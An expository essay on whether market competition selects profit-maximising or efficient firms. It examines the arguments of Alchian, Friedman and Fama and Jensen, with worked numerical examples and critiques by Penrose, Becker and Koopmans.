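# Does competition select efficient organisations? The arguments of Alchian, Friedman, and Fama and Jensen

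## What it means to say that competition selects firms

Economists usually explain prices, wages and output by assuming that firms maximise profit. But managers have often told researchers that they use rules of thumb and customary mark-ups, and don't try to work out the quantities that the theory calls for. One answer is that the managers' reasoning matters little, because competition removes the firms whose decisions turn out badly. This is a selection argument, meaning one that infers something about firms from the fact that they survived competition. Three works gave the idea its best-known forms. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, applied it to what economists can predict; Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, applied it to the assumption of profit maximisation; and Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*,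 applied it to the way organisations separate ownership from decision-making.

### The rule that managers did not follow

Profit maximisation means choosing the action with the highest profit, or the highest expected profit where outcomes are uncertain. Textbooks apply this to a firm's output by comparing marginal cost, which is what one more unit adds to the firm's costs, with marginal revenue, which is what it adds to the firm's receipts. Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves a day at £2.00 and would have to cut its price to £1.99 to sell 101. Its receipts would rise from £200.00 to £200.99, so the extra loaf brings in 99p. The bakery gains from baking that loaf if it costs 60p to make and loses if it costs £1.20. Profit therefore peaks at the output where marginal cost equals marginal revenue. Marginal revenue equals the price only under perfect competition, where each firm is too small to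 move the price.

In 1939 the Oxford economists R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch compared this doctrine with what businessmen told them. They wrote that for the theory to apply, managers would have to form some idea, even an implicit one, of how strongly sales respond to price (the elasticity of demand), and then try to equate marginal revenue and marginal cost. They reported that many of the businessmen, perhaps most, made no such effort, and that most of those who did thought the information almost irrelevant to pricing (quoted in the blog post *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price*, 2013). John Maynard Keynes remarked, also in 1939, that most businessmen expected a policy of equating marginal revenue and marginal cost to bankrupt anyone who tried it.

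The firms instead priced at "full cost". Mongin (1997), in *The Marginalist Controversy*, explains that a company using this method estimates its average cost at an output it regards as normal, then adds one or more percentage margins. Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, noted that, on the usual theory, a price that ignores demand in this way could maximise profit only by accident. Suppose that a firm's average cost is £10 and it adds 10 per cent, for a price of £11, while each additional unit costs £8 to make. The standard formula for the profit-maximising price is (P − MC)/P = 1/e, where P is the price, MC is marginal cost and e is the elasticity of demand. It gives £12 if e is 3 and £10 if e is 5. The firm, which has not tried to estimate e, maximises profit at £11 only if e happens to be about 3.7.

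This was thin evidence. Hall and Hitch had a sample of 38 firms, which Mongin calls unrepresentative. According to Heflebower, only thirteen of them belonged to industries with many sellers, and Hall and Hitch did not clearly separate firms that had agreed prices with their rivals from firms that only watched them. Some firms also admitted that they might charge less than full cost in a deep slump, so demand had some effect on their prices. Hall and Hitch's own explanation of rigid prices also conflicted with their findings. They suggested that rivals match a price cut but not a price rise, so a firm loses many customers by raising its price and gains few by lowering it. Mongin points out that this explanation requires firms to maximise profit and know something about their demand, and Hall and Hitch had just denied that firms have such knowledge.

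### The marginalist controversy

The quarrel reached the *American Economic Review* in 1946, this time over wages. Richard Lester, an American labour economist, had noticed that employment in some industries had grown more in the southern United States than in the North, even though a minimum wage introduced around 1940 had made southern labour relatively dearer in those industries. He asked companies how they responded when their relative costs rose. Their most frequent answer was that they made production more efficient, followed by installing labour-saving equipment, increasing sales effort, and changing the price or quality of the product. Cutting output and employment, the response at the centre of the competitive model, came last. Lester concluded from the most frequent answer that a firm that can become more efficient after wages rise was presumably forgoing profit before.

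Fritz Machlup, who defended the marginal theory, replied that questionnaires produce unrepresentative samples and ambiguous answers, and that Lester's results counted only against the simplest textbook model, short-run profit maximisation under perfect competition. He also compared the marginal theory to a theory of overtaking on the highway, in which the driver estimates the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the possible acceleration. A real driver, as Machlup (1967) put it when he returned to the analogy twenty years later in the lecture *Theories of the Firm*, just sizes up the situation and goes ahead. The theory can still predict that fog will slow the traffic, though not that it will slow any particular driver. Similarly, Machlup argued, price theory can predict how a wage increase will affect the price of cotton textiles, but was never meant to predict what a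 given corporation will charge. He accepted that this works only where firms are numerous, and that when there are only a handful of sellers one has to know more about each.

This is a good defence against the complaint that managers do not make such calculations, but a weaker one against Lester. As Mongin explains, Lester's evidence bore on the kind of prediction that Machlup claimed the theory could make, namely which way employment moves when wages change.

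Accounts of how the dispute ended differ. Machlup thought that it "ended in a draw" if the attackers had wanted to overthrow marginal analysis and the defenders to secure it for good. Mongin reports that most American economists thought the matter settled in favour of the marginal theory after a conference in 1953, where Heflebower argued that full-cost pricing was compatible with profit maximisation. Mongin is not impressed by this settlement, because Heflebower had shown that margins rose and fell roughly with the business cycle but did not try to test the pricing formula above, which could have been used to predict how much they should move. *Friedman's 1953 essay and the marginalist controversy* (2009), a chapter in a volume on Friedman's legacy, gives that essay a major part in the resolution. Friedman held that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with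 experience, so on his view interviews about how managers reason could not refute the theory.

Machlup's argument assumes that managers, like his driver, at least look at the conditions they face. Selection is a different reason why the theory's predictions might hold, and it would work even if no manager paid attention to those conditions.

### What selection requires

Alchian considered a case very close to Lester's, in which wages rise and every businessman says he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that already use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs and a better chance of surviving. As high-cost firms close, the average amount of labour per unit of capital falls, although no firm has changed its own ratio. The businessmen's answers are all true, and so is the economist's prediction that higher wages would reduce the amount of labour per unit of capital.

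Numbers make the mechanism plainer. Imagine 100 firms with one machine each; 50 of them employ six workers and 50 employ four, so that the average is five. Wages rise, and half of the six-worker firms close. The remaining 75 firms employ 350 workers, or 4.67 per machine. In symbols, let z be a firm's number of workers per machine and w the factor by which the firm grows: 0 if it closes, 1 if it carries on at the same size. If the survivors keep their z, then

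change in the average of z = Cov(z, w) / (average of w).

Cov is the covariance, which is negative when firms with a high z tend to have a low w. Here it is −0.25 and the average of w is 0.75, so the average of z falls by 0.25/0.75, or a third of a worker.

The formula also shows that any process of selection needs variety among the firms. If all 100 had employed five workers, the wage rise would have affected them all equally, and closures would have shrunk the industry without changing its ratio of workers to machines.

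The traits must also last, or spread by copying. If firms picked new staffing levels at random every January, one year's closures would not affect which staffing levels were common the next year. Copying can partly serve the role that inheritance serves in biology. Alchian observed that firms imitate what visibly successful firms have in common, and he gave conventional mark-ups as one result. A manager who adds 10 per cent because everyone in the trade does may be following a rule that spread because earlier firms succeeded with it, without knowing why it worked or whether it still does.

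Finally, survival or growth has to depend on the trait. If factories close because of random fires, or if rich families cover the losses of the six-worker firms, we should not expect the average to fall. It would fall even if every firm stayed open, provided the four-worker firms grew faster than the six-worker firms.

### Organisations, and who bears their costs

Much of the later debate concerns a less tangible trait than workers per machine. This is the organisational form, the set of contracts that determines who decides, who monitors and who receives what is left over. Two law firms can do the same work for the same clients, one as a partnership and the other as a corporation with outside shareholders. The residual claimant is whoever has the right to the net cash flow after all promised payments, and so bears the remaining risk. In the partnership, the partners are the residual claimants.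 They share what remains after salaries and rent, and take home less in a bad year.

Organisational forms differ in what it costs to keep people with conflicting interests working together. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave these agency costs their standard definition in 1976. Gindis (2020) explains in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition* that they added together what owners spend on monitoring, what managers spend on bonding (giving guarantees of good conduct), and a "residual loss", the output lost because full enforcement would cost more than it saves. Agency costs also include the cost of writing the contracts. In a restaurant, for example, the owner pays a bookkeeper to check the till, the hired manager puts down a deposit, and a little food is still stolen.

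The history of that definition bears on the quarrel of the 1940s. Jensen and Meckling set out to defend, in a lecture, the view that the business of business is to maximise profits, but became convinced that profit maximisation did not describe what goes on in firms. They reasoned that only individuals act, and that the chance of many self-interested individuals together behaving like a single maximiser was, in Jensen's later words, "close to zero". Hall and Hitch had earlier reached a similar doubt by asking businessmen.

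Agency costs are part of an organisation's private cost, the cost it bears itself, because they fall on the organisation and the people who contract with it. A paper mill's private cost includes timber, wages and auditors. An external cost is harm that an organisation causes but others bear, such as the catch lost by fishermen downstream of the mill.

A firm with lower private costs than its rival can impose higher external costs. Suppose one mill makes a tonne of paper for £500 and does £200 of damage to the river, while a cleaner mill spends £560 and does £20 of damage. At a market price of £540, the dirty mill makes a profit and the clean one closes. The survivor supplies paper at the lower private cost, so it is privately efficient, but it is not socially efficient because each tonne costs society £700, compared with £580 at the clean mill.

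Economists usually state the social standard in terms derived from Vilfredo Pareto. Madra's *Auction or selection* explains that an allocation is efficient when no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. The dirty mill's survival fails this test because cleaner production would cost £60 more per tonne and spare the fishermen £180, so they could pay the mill £100 to change its methods and both sides would gain. However, they might not be able to strike and enforce such a bargain, and competition among paper mills does not bring it about.

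### Three conclusions from survival

Writers on selection often treat three conclusions as one, though each needs separate support. Alchian argues that an economist who knows the conditions for survival can predict which kinds of firm will prosper, whatever the firms intend. Friedman's as-if claim is that economists may treat firms as though they maximised returns, because firms that behave very differently tend not to last. Fama and Jensen argue that, unless some authority dictates otherwise, the organisational form that survives in an activity is the one that delivers what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs, including agency costs.

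The firms with one machine each show that one of these claims can be true while another is false. An economist could correctly predict that more expensive labour would lower the average number of workers per machine, even if a firm with three workers, which nobody had tried, would have earned more than a firm with four. In that case none of the surviving firms would be maximising profit. The fall in the average from 5 to 4.67 would also be no evidence of whether partnerships or corporations run such firms at lower cost. And if one form were the cheapest, that might be because other people bore part of its costs, as the fishermen did with the dirty mill.

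## Alchian's argument that markets keep whoever does better than rivals

Alchian began by arguing that "maximise profit" gives a manager no guidance when the future is uncertain. He had met this difficulty in the late 1940s while studying the cost of military aircraft at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) describes how Alchian tested the "learning curves" that contractors used to predict how much labour each successive plane would need. For a run of 1,000 planes, the predictions were off by 25 per cent on average. With errors that large, a planner who expects one bomber to cost 10 per cent less than another can't be confident that it will turn out cheaper.

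### Choosing between spreads of outcomes

Under uncertainty, each action has a spread of possible outcomes, and the spreads of different actions overlap. Suppose a baker can either open a second shop, which is equally likely to earn £100,000 or lose £40,000, or stay open later, which is equally likely to earn £10,000 or £30,000. The shop has the higher average, £30,000 against £20,000, but it could ruin her. Alchian, who credited the point to the economist Gerhard Tintner, thought it "nonsensical" to ask which of two such actions maximises profit, since either might turn out to earn more. The baker can sensibly ask which spread she prefers, but her answer will depend on her savings and how willing she is to take risks.

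A manager facing uncertainty could maximise expected profit, the average of the possible profits weighted by their probabilities. Alchian correctly objected that this ignores how widely those profits are spread, though an owner who doesn't mind risk may be happy to ignore it too. He was also right that no rule can guarantee the highest realised profit, but it doesn't follow that managers have no sensible way to choose. The rest of his argument doesn't need that conclusion, because it concerns what happens to firms after they have chosen.

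### Positive profits and the road out of Chicago

Firms that make losses eventually close, and firms that make profits carry on, whatever their managers were trying to do. Survival therefore depends on what Alchian called "realized positive profits", which can be far below the maximum. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. He compared this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. If every bakery in a town wastes a third of its flour except one that wastes a quarter, that one will prosper, but its success doesn't show that wasting a quarter of the flour is the best way to bake.

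Alchian added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful. For example, 100 bakers in a town might open a second shop while another 100 stay open later. If about 50 of the first group earn £100,000 and nobody in the second group earns more than £30,000, a list of the town's most profitable bakers will include only people who took the gamble. It will leave out the 50 or so who took it and lost.

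To separate the effect of selection from that of good judgement, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago by car and picking their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and an economist who knows which one can predict that soon all the cars still moving will be on it. If the petrol then moves to another road, some stranded drivers can start again and the previously lucky ones run out, so the traffic shifts to the new road although no driver has changed route. Alchian described the moving drivers as "adopted" by their environment, though an onlooker might call them far-sighted and say that they had adapted to it.

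The economist's prediction depends on knowing which road has petrol and on somebody having taken that road. If nobody had, the economist could have predicted only that all the cars would stop.

The wage rise among the 100 one-machine firms works in the same way, and none of the survivors employs the new average of 4.67 workers. Alchian used Alfred Marshall's term "representative firm" for a set of averages like this, and noted that it need not resemble any actual producer. Because the economist's prediction is about the averages, Alchian concluded that questionnaires like Lester's could not show whether the marginal theory was valid. He was right about questions on how managers decide, but a survey of each firm's workers and machines before and after a wage rise could test the prediction.

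### The coin-tossers of Paris

Alchian used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to illustrate how luck, rather than skill, could explain why some firms last for a century. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins against each other, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. Alchian reported that a "hundred-odd" pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, "a dozen or so" after a thousand years.

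He gave no formula, but it is easy to check the numbers. Half the pairs stop after two tosses, because the player who was ahead loses the second one. More generally, the chance that a pair has not yet returned to equality after 2n tosses equals the chance of getting exactly n heads in 2n tosses:

P(still playing after 2n tosses) = C(2n, n) / 2^(2n) ≈ 1/√(πn).

Here C(2n, n) is the number of ways to arrange n heads among 2n tosses, and the approximation is good when n is large. Ten years of play comes to about 105 million tosses, so n is about 52.6 million and the chance of still playing is about 1 in 12,900. Of the million pairs, 78 remain. Over a thousand years n is a hundred times larger, so the chance is ten times smaller and about 8 pairs remain. Both counts are a little below Alchian's figures but of the same order of magnitude.

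The player who wins the first toss is like a firm that starts with one coin of capital and closes when it has none. No firm has any skill, yet a few last for centuries. A firm that has lasted one year has a 71 per cent chance of lasting a second, while a firm that has lasted a hundred years has a 99.5 per cent chance of lasting one more. The old firms are safer because they have built up capital by luck, but someone who saw only these survival rates might think they had learnt something.

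Alchian concluded that we can infer nothing from a firm's age until we know how many firms started, and how large, risky and frequent their commitments were. He suggested that the real world might have fewer old firms than pure luck would produce. This doesn't show that real firms survive by luck. One could test that by checking whether the survivors share some trait that the failures lacked, or whether they win more than half of their later tosses.

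### Copying, and trial and error

Alchian first showed what selection could do on its own, though he did not believe that managers act at random. He then added purposeful behaviour back into the model, as imitation and trial and error.

Managers copy successful firms partly because they have no better guide for their decisions, and partly to keep up with rivals. Copying also protects them from blame, since a manager who departs from custom and fails has no excuse. When conditions change, though, success may depend on dropping the custom in time. Alchian noted that people call those who do this innovators if they succeed and reckless if they fail. He also thought that imperfect copying could produce new ideas. A restaurant that copies a rival's famous stew slightly wrong may end up with a better one, which others then copy. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive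 profit to natural selection. He did not explain what in a firm could keep its behaviour stable, as genes do in an organism, and Sidney Winter later emphasised this gap.

Alchian named two conditions for a firm to reach the maximum by trial and error, without calculating it. The firm must be able to tell whether a trial has succeeded, and it must be able to reach the best position through steps that are all improvements. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of one rock, but it may have to climb down first or jump to reach the top of the mound.

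Suppose a café earns £50,000 a year with two staff, £60,000 with three, £55,000 with four, £52,000 with five and £90,000 with six, because six people can run an evening service. If the owner starts with two, adds or removes one person at a time and keeps only the changes that raise earnings, she will stop at three.

A changing environment makes it hard even to tell whether a trial worked. If the café hires a fourth person in the same month that a large office opens next door, the owner can't tell from higher takings whether the hire was a good idea. Alchian concluded that in such conditions a firm cannot work its way to the best position by experiment, and that a bad trial may put it out of business. Instead, many firms try different things at once, which reveals what works. He called this a "blanketing shotgun process". He said he could not prove whether economic life meets the two conditions,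 but that the available evidence seemed "overwhelmingly unfavorable".

### What was tried, and what survived

In Alchian's account, how common a practice becomes depends on how likely firms are to try it and how likely it is to survive once tried. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 new firms sell through shops and 10 by mail order. If a fifth of the shops and three-fifths of the mail-order firms survive, 198 shops and 6 mail-order firms remain. Shops then outnumber mail-order firms by 33 to 1, although a mail-order firm is three times as likely to survive.

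If each new batch of 1,000 founders copied the survivors in proportion to their numbers, mail-order firms would become the majority among survivors in the fifth batch. This requires conditions to stay the same for all five batches, and founders to copy the feature that matters. Even then, a third method that would let nine-tenths of its users survive would have no users if nobody ever tried it.

This is why Alchian warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms' actions will converge on the best one. Success comes from the actions firms try, "not from some set of perfect actions". He applied the warning to his own kind of prediction as well. Our confidence about the effects of a minimum wage or a tax should depend on how close firms were to the best arrangement beforehand. For example, if many of the six-worker firms were already failing before wages rose,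 some of the later fall in the average would have happened anyway.

Alchian allowed that survival "may push" the surviving firms towards the optimum, and some readers have treated this possible tendency as a definite result. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Armen A. Alchian* says he concluded that the survivors will be firms whose managers came close to maximising profit. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* is closer to what he wrote, since it denies that he argued that firms act as if they maximise. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, use his paper to support a bolder claim. They suggest that the apparent defects of profitable firms, such as bureaucracy and agency costs, may make those firms more efficient, and that the persistence of these defects is a strong argument for thinking so, because competition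 would have removed any that were really costly. But persistence is weak evidence because, as the mail-order example shows, a costly practice can remain common when few founders have tried anything else.

Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to write up his idea, made a better argument for convergence. In *On maximizing profits*, Enke (1951) argued that where competition is intense, only firms that have found the best position or one very near it, by luck or by skill, will survive in the long run. Economists can then make predictions about the whole industry as if every firm knew how to maximise its profit.

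Suppose bakers use three methods, which cost £1.00, 90p and 80p a loaf, including a normal return on capital. At a price of £1.05, all of them make a profit and survive. If the 80p bakers expand and others copy them until the price falls to 80p, only bakers using the 80p method avoid a loss. But a 70p method that nobody has tried would be better still. Enke's conclusion therefore requires strong competition among firms that have already tried something close to the best method. Alchian had already rejected a shortcut of this kind, writing that treating positive and maximum profits as the same thing under perfect competition hides an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption". Friedman took up the stronger idea two years after Enke.

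### Penrose's objections

Edith Penrose, later known for her theory of how firms grow, criticised Alchian in the *American Economic Review* in 1952. Levallois explains in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* that she thought an analogy meant to explain something must compare processes that are alike in the ways that matter, though she accepted analogies that only enliven a dull exposition. She thought firms and organisms differ in an important way, because people run firms with deliberate aims. She argued that a theory with no place for the businessman's search for profit leaves out the main cause of what firms do, and that calling innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained.

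Penrose also worried, on political grounds, that talk of natural selection makes the growth of large firms seem natural and even inevitable. She cited a remark attributed to John D. Rockefeller that the growth of a large business is "merely a survival of the fittest". She accepted that Alchian had tried to avoid the value judgements of Herbert Spencer, the Victorian writer who applied evolution to society, but thought Alchian's analogy was open to the same basic objections.

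Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on biology. An early draft had not mentioned biology, and readers had urged him to add the comparison to make the argument easier to understand. Penrose answered by quoting Alchian's own statement that the approach "embodies the principles of biological evolution and natural selection".

I think Alchian was right about the logic, since his examples of the travellers and the coin-tossers don't depend on biology. Levallois's article on Alchian argues that the reasoning draws less on biology than on statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the steady pressure of a gas from the random movements of its molecules. Alchian mentioned both sciences in a November 1949 letter to Friedman, who refereed the paper.

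Penrose had other objections that don't depend on the analogy. In one, she asked why businessmen can't know the conditions for survival if economists can. Garcia Gojon (2023), in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, summarises Alchian's answer that knowing the conditions is different from knowing how to meet them. For example, everyone knows that a restaurant must cover its rent, but few people know which menu will do it. The answer is reasonable, but it also limits what the economist can predict, because someone who knows only about the rent can't say which restaurants will last. The wage example works because the economist knows more specifically that higher wages hurt firms that use a lot of labour.

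In her rejoinder, Penrose argued that a model without motives has to assume intense competition because it cannot explain it. Plants and animals multiply without planning to, but new firms appear because somebody expects to make money. Alchian, for example, took his thousands of travellers as given. Penrose had also pointed out that firms try to change their environment to suit themselves. A rich enough traveller could pay for a petrol station on his own road, and an economist relying on the old map would then be wrong about who keeps moving.

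### Random shoppers

In 1962 the Chicago economist Gary Becker showed that the law of demand (people buy less of a good when its price rises) requires neither rational choice nor the removal of those who choose badly.

Suppose that each of 1,000 shoppers has £60 to spend on tea and coffee, and divides it between them at random. Some spend nearly everything on tea and some almost nothing, but on average they spend £30. If tea costs £3 a packet, the average shopper buys 10 packets; if it costs £5, she buys 6. In symbols, if I is income, p is the price of tea and α is the share of income that a shopper spends on it, then

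average purchases of tea = (average of α) × I/p.

Becker's shoppers were equally likely to choose any point on the budget line, so the average of α is a half. Peck (2006) points out that any other distribution with an average strictly between 0 and 1 would also give a downward-sloping demand curve. Although none of the shoppers maximises anything, their average purchases are exactly those of a single consumer who maximises a standard textbook utility function.

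Part of the fall from 10 packets to 6 occurs because more expensive tea makes the shoppers poorer. To remove this effect, suppose that coffee costs £3 throughout and that each shopper has a budget of £80 when tea goes up to £5, just enough to buy the old average of 10 packets of each. They now spend an average of £40 on tea and buy 8 packets, still fewer than before. Their limited budget is enough to produce this result. Becker extended the argument to firms, since even an irrational firm has to cover its costs.

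The Austrian-school economist Israel Kirzner was not convinced that Becker had got rid of rationality. Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that Kirzner objected that Becker's consumers take prices as given. If shoppers want more tea than the shops have, somebody has to notice and raise the price, and Becker's model does not include that person.

Economists have used Becker's result to defend the theory of rational choice, arguing that its predictions can hold even if people are irrational. By the same reasoning, a correct prediction that demand will fall when a price rises is no evidence that anyone is maximising. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, call this defence "weak" and argue that it has had a bad influence on the design of experiments. They survey six experiments that used Becker's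 random consumer as the alternative to a rational one. Observing individuals can help to distinguish random consumers from rational ones, because a single random shopper will quite often buy more tea after its price rises, even though the average amount bought by a thousand such shoppers falls.

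## Friedman's argument that survival justifies treating firms as profit maximisers

Three years after Alchian used selection to do without the assumption that firms maximise profit, Friedman used it to defend that assumption. His selection argument takes up one paragraph of a forty-page essay, most of which is about how to judge a theory.

### Leaves and billiard players

Friedman held that economists should judge a theory by comparing its predictions with experience. The predictions can be about the past, as long as the person making them doesn't yet know the facts. Economists can become more confident in a theory if many observations could have contradicted it and none did, but they can never prove it, because other theories will always fit the same facts. Friedman gave the example of a tax on one good that raises its price by the full amount of the tax. This would happen in a competitive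 industry with constant costs, or with a monopolist facing a demand curve of a particular shape. It would also happen if bakers ignored demand and always charged 20p more than a loaf cost them.

On this view, a theory's assumptions don't have to describe the world accurately. Physicists give the distance s that a body falls in t seconds as s = ½gt², where g is about 32 feet per second per second, so a ball dropped from a 64-foot roof should land after two seconds. The formula holds exactly only in a vacuum. It works well for a compact ball in ordinary air, but badly for a feather or for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there. Nobody could have discovered this just by checking whether the air pressure was close enough to zero. Friedman added that the hypothesis must state where the formula works.

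He then made up an example to resemble theories in the social sciences. The hypothesis is that leaves grow around a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get, given its neighbours, and knew enough physics to find it. This correctly predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so if something shades that side. In fact, more leaves grow where there is more sun, without any of them seeking it.

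Friedman's other example, which he had used before with the statistician Leonard Savage, was an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he knew the formulas for the best angles and could work them out instantly. Friedman trusted this hypothesis because a player who could not get roughly the same results would not be an expert. The argument is stronger for billiard players than for firms, since we call a player an expert only after he has played well, while a firm that is still open may just not have been forced out of business yet.

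### The paragraph on natural selection

Friedman thought it "only a short step" from these examples to firms. He claimed that, under a wide range of circumstances, individual firms behave as if they were trying to maximise their expected returns and had all the information needed to succeed. He gave little weight to businessmen who said they priced at average cost. He wrote that asking them was about as good a test of the theory as asking octogenarians to explain their long lives would be of a theory of longevity. The comparison also counts against careless selection arguments, because we can learn little from the habits of octogenarians unless we know how many people with the same habits died young.

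Friedman argued that a firm's behaviour can have any cause, including habit and chance. If the behaviour happens to match what an informed maximiser would do, the firm prospers and gains resources to expand. If it does not, the firm tends to lose resources and can survive only with resources from outside. Friedman concluded that, given natural selection, economists can accept the profit-maximisation hypothesis largely because it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival".

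Friedman was wrong to allow firms' behaviour to have any cause, because selection needs traits that last, such as habits. It cannot work on choices that a firm makes at random each year, a problem Sidney Winter emphasised in 1964.

Friedman's proviso about outside resources takes up only half a sentence, but it is important. A rich owner may cover a bakery's losses because she loves the trade, or a government may do so to save jobs, and the bakery can then survive for as long as the money lasts. But banks and investors also supply outside money, often because they expect a return. A drug company may lose money for ten years before it sells anything and still be maximising its expected returns throughout.

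Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, distinguish two versions of the selection argument. In the first, firms fund their operations from the profits they retain, so the most profitable firms grow fastest. In the second, investors favour firms that look profitable, and the rest cannot raise enough capital. Friedman's wording fits the first version better. The second selects profitable firms only as reliably as investors can identify them.

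### The evidence he thought more important

Friedman considered the profit-maximisation hypothesis's record in use "even more important" evidence than natural selection. Economists had applied the hypothesis to countless specific problems and had repeatedly found nothing to contradict it. He admitted that this record was extremely hard to document because it was scattered through works on other subjects. As indirect evidence, he cited the hypothesis's long use and the lack of a coherent, widely accepted alternative.

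This is another selection argument, applied to theories instead of firms, and it has a similar weakness. A theory may last because nobody has worked out a better one, just as shops outnumbered mail-order firms because few founders had tried mail order. Earlier in the essay, Friedman wrote that economists are slow to weed out unsuccessful hypotheses, which are "seldom downed for good". If so, a hypothesis's survival is weak evidence that it is true.

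The theory's record was also more mixed than Friedman implied. In a footnote, he noted that Lester had cited two cases in which employment did not respond as the marginal theory predicts: the Papen plan, a German employment programme of 1932, and a set of changes in American minimum wages. Among the other contributors to the dispute whom Friedman listed, only George Stigler had mentioned this evidence. Friedman was right that the two sides should have argued about cases like these instead of about how managers think, but he did not examine the cases himself.

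Successful applications are also weaker evidence for a theory when a rival theory makes the same predictions. Friedman's own rule is that economists should reject a hypothesis if its predictions fail more often than those of an alternative, and Becker's model of random shoppers predicts the law of demand as well as a model of maximisers does.

### Where Friedman parts from Alchian

Friedman acknowledged Alchian's "important paper" in a footnote, and described his own example of the leaves as independent in origin but similar in spirit. Alchian had written that plants grow to the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster. But Alchian, unlike Friedman, used his example to argue that it was "not even necessary" to suppose that each firm acts as if it had the economist's diagrams, since a physicist does not suppose that atoms know the laws of nature.

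Alchian and Friedman also disagreed about what a firm must do to survive. For Alchian, any positive profit is enough. Friedman mentioned only firms that behave like maximisers and firms that tend to lose resources, which leaves out firms that do neither. Suppose that three bakeries each start with £100,000 and reinvest all they earn. One makes 10 per cent a year, the most that any bakery could, another makes 6 per cent, and the last loses 5 per cent. After ten years they have about £259,000, £179,000 and £60,000. The 6 per cent bakery is not maximising, yet it has grown without outside help, and its share of the three bakeries' capital has risen from 33 to 36 per cent. After fifty years its share would fall to 14 per cent if nothing else changed.

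Friedman's account is accurate if the best bakery's expansion lowers the price of bread until the 6 per cent bakery makes a loss. Enke's argument required this strong competition, but Friedman did not state it as a condition.

Friedman also wrote of expected returns, but a firm can pay its bills only with the returns it actually gets. In the earlier example, 100 bakers each open a second shop and earn £100,000 or lose £40,000, while another 100 stay open later and earn £10,000 or £30,000. If every baker has savings of £30,000, about 50 of those who open a shop will go bankrupt, even though the shop has the higher expected return. All 100 who stay open later will survive. The surviving shop-openers will have about £6.5 million between them, and the bakers who stayed open later will have £5 million. So selection favours the bakers who maximised their expected returns if we measure it by the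 survivors' total money, but it favours the cautious bakers if we count surviving firms.

In a footnote, Friedman accepted Alchian's point, taken from Tintner, that nobody can deliberately maximise profit in advance when the outcome is uncertain. He defined "expected returns" broadly enough to cover either the average amount of money or the average utility, the value that the decision-maker places on each outcome. He then largely passed over the matter because it was not basic to his argument about method. That is fair for the argument about method, but it causes a problem for the selection argument. A nervous baker who stays open later for peace of mind may be maximising her expected utility, but peace of mind will not bring her extra capital.

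Finally, Alchian made predictions about populations of firms, while Friedman made a claim about individual firms. In the example of the 100 one-machine firms, an economist who expected each of the 50 six-worker firms to cut its staff when wages rose would have correctly predicted a fall in the industry's average staff, but would have been wrong about all 50 firms. Friedman could reply that the theory is meant to predict only what happens in markets, just as his hypothesis about leaves is meant to predict only their density. But then his claim about individual firms is unnecessary, and selection does not support it.

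Alchian had foreseen that readers might use his paper in this way. He accepted that it could give them reasons why the ordinary theory might predict outcomes, but reminded them of the dangers he had described. Vromen (2011), in *Allusions to Evolution*, sees the main contrast between the two as being that Alchian warned economists not to let selection make them overconfident, whereas Friedman used selection to restore or increase their confidence. According to Vromen, later Chicago economists such as Becker and Gordon Tullock took Friedman's argument for granted and applied it to biology, although Friedman himself had not urged biologists to adopt it. Tullock, for example, titled a 1971 article about a small bird "The Coal Tit as a Careful Shopper".

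### Koopmans's objection

In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans objected to Friedman's argument. He argued that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should "postulate that basis itself" rather than profit maximisation, since selection implies profit maximisation only in certain circumstances (quoted in Blume and Easley).

In the bakery example that illustrated Enke's argument, an economist who assumes that bakers maximise their returns with full knowledge will predict a price of 70p a loaf, the cost of the method that nobody has tried. An economist who assumes only that profitable bakers expand and loss-making bakers close will predict 80p, the cost of the best method in use. The second economist can also explain that 70p would have been the right prediction if somebody had tried the 70p method and conditions had stayed the same for long enough.

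Friedman preferred the explanation that leaves grow where there is sun to the hypothesis that they seek it, because the growth explanation belongs to a theory that applies to more cases and has survived more tests. By the same standard, he should have preferred a theory of how firms grow and fail to the claim that they act as if they maximise profit.

Blume and Easley split the selection argument into the claim that markets remove firms that do not maximise profit and the claim that ordinary equilibrium theory describes the resulting market. They read Koopmans as attacking the second claim. Their own model supports him, because in it profit maximisers can drive out the other firms without the market ever stabilising.

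### What the argument can support

A defender of Friedman can answer that the as-if claim is only a summary. The statement that leaves seek sunlight condenses a list of rules, one for a tree in a level field, another for a tree on a northern slope, and so on. Similarly, an economist can use the maximising model to predict how a tax on flour will affect the price of bread, without tracing every bakery's growth or bankruptcy. Friedman pointed out that a more general theory is not always worth the extra work. Someone timing a ball dropped from a roof, for example, does not need to calculate the air resistance.

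This answers Koopmans well where the summary predicts well, which researchers can check. Friedman gave an example that could easily have turned out false. If firms in competitive industries pursue only money, racial or religious discrimination in their hiring should not depend on the employers' prejudices. Discrimination should be significant only where other employees object to working with members of a group or customers object to buying from them. He expected economists to find this more believable than sociologists would, because similar assumptions had worked for economists elsewhere, but he held that the decisive test was whether it fitted the facts.

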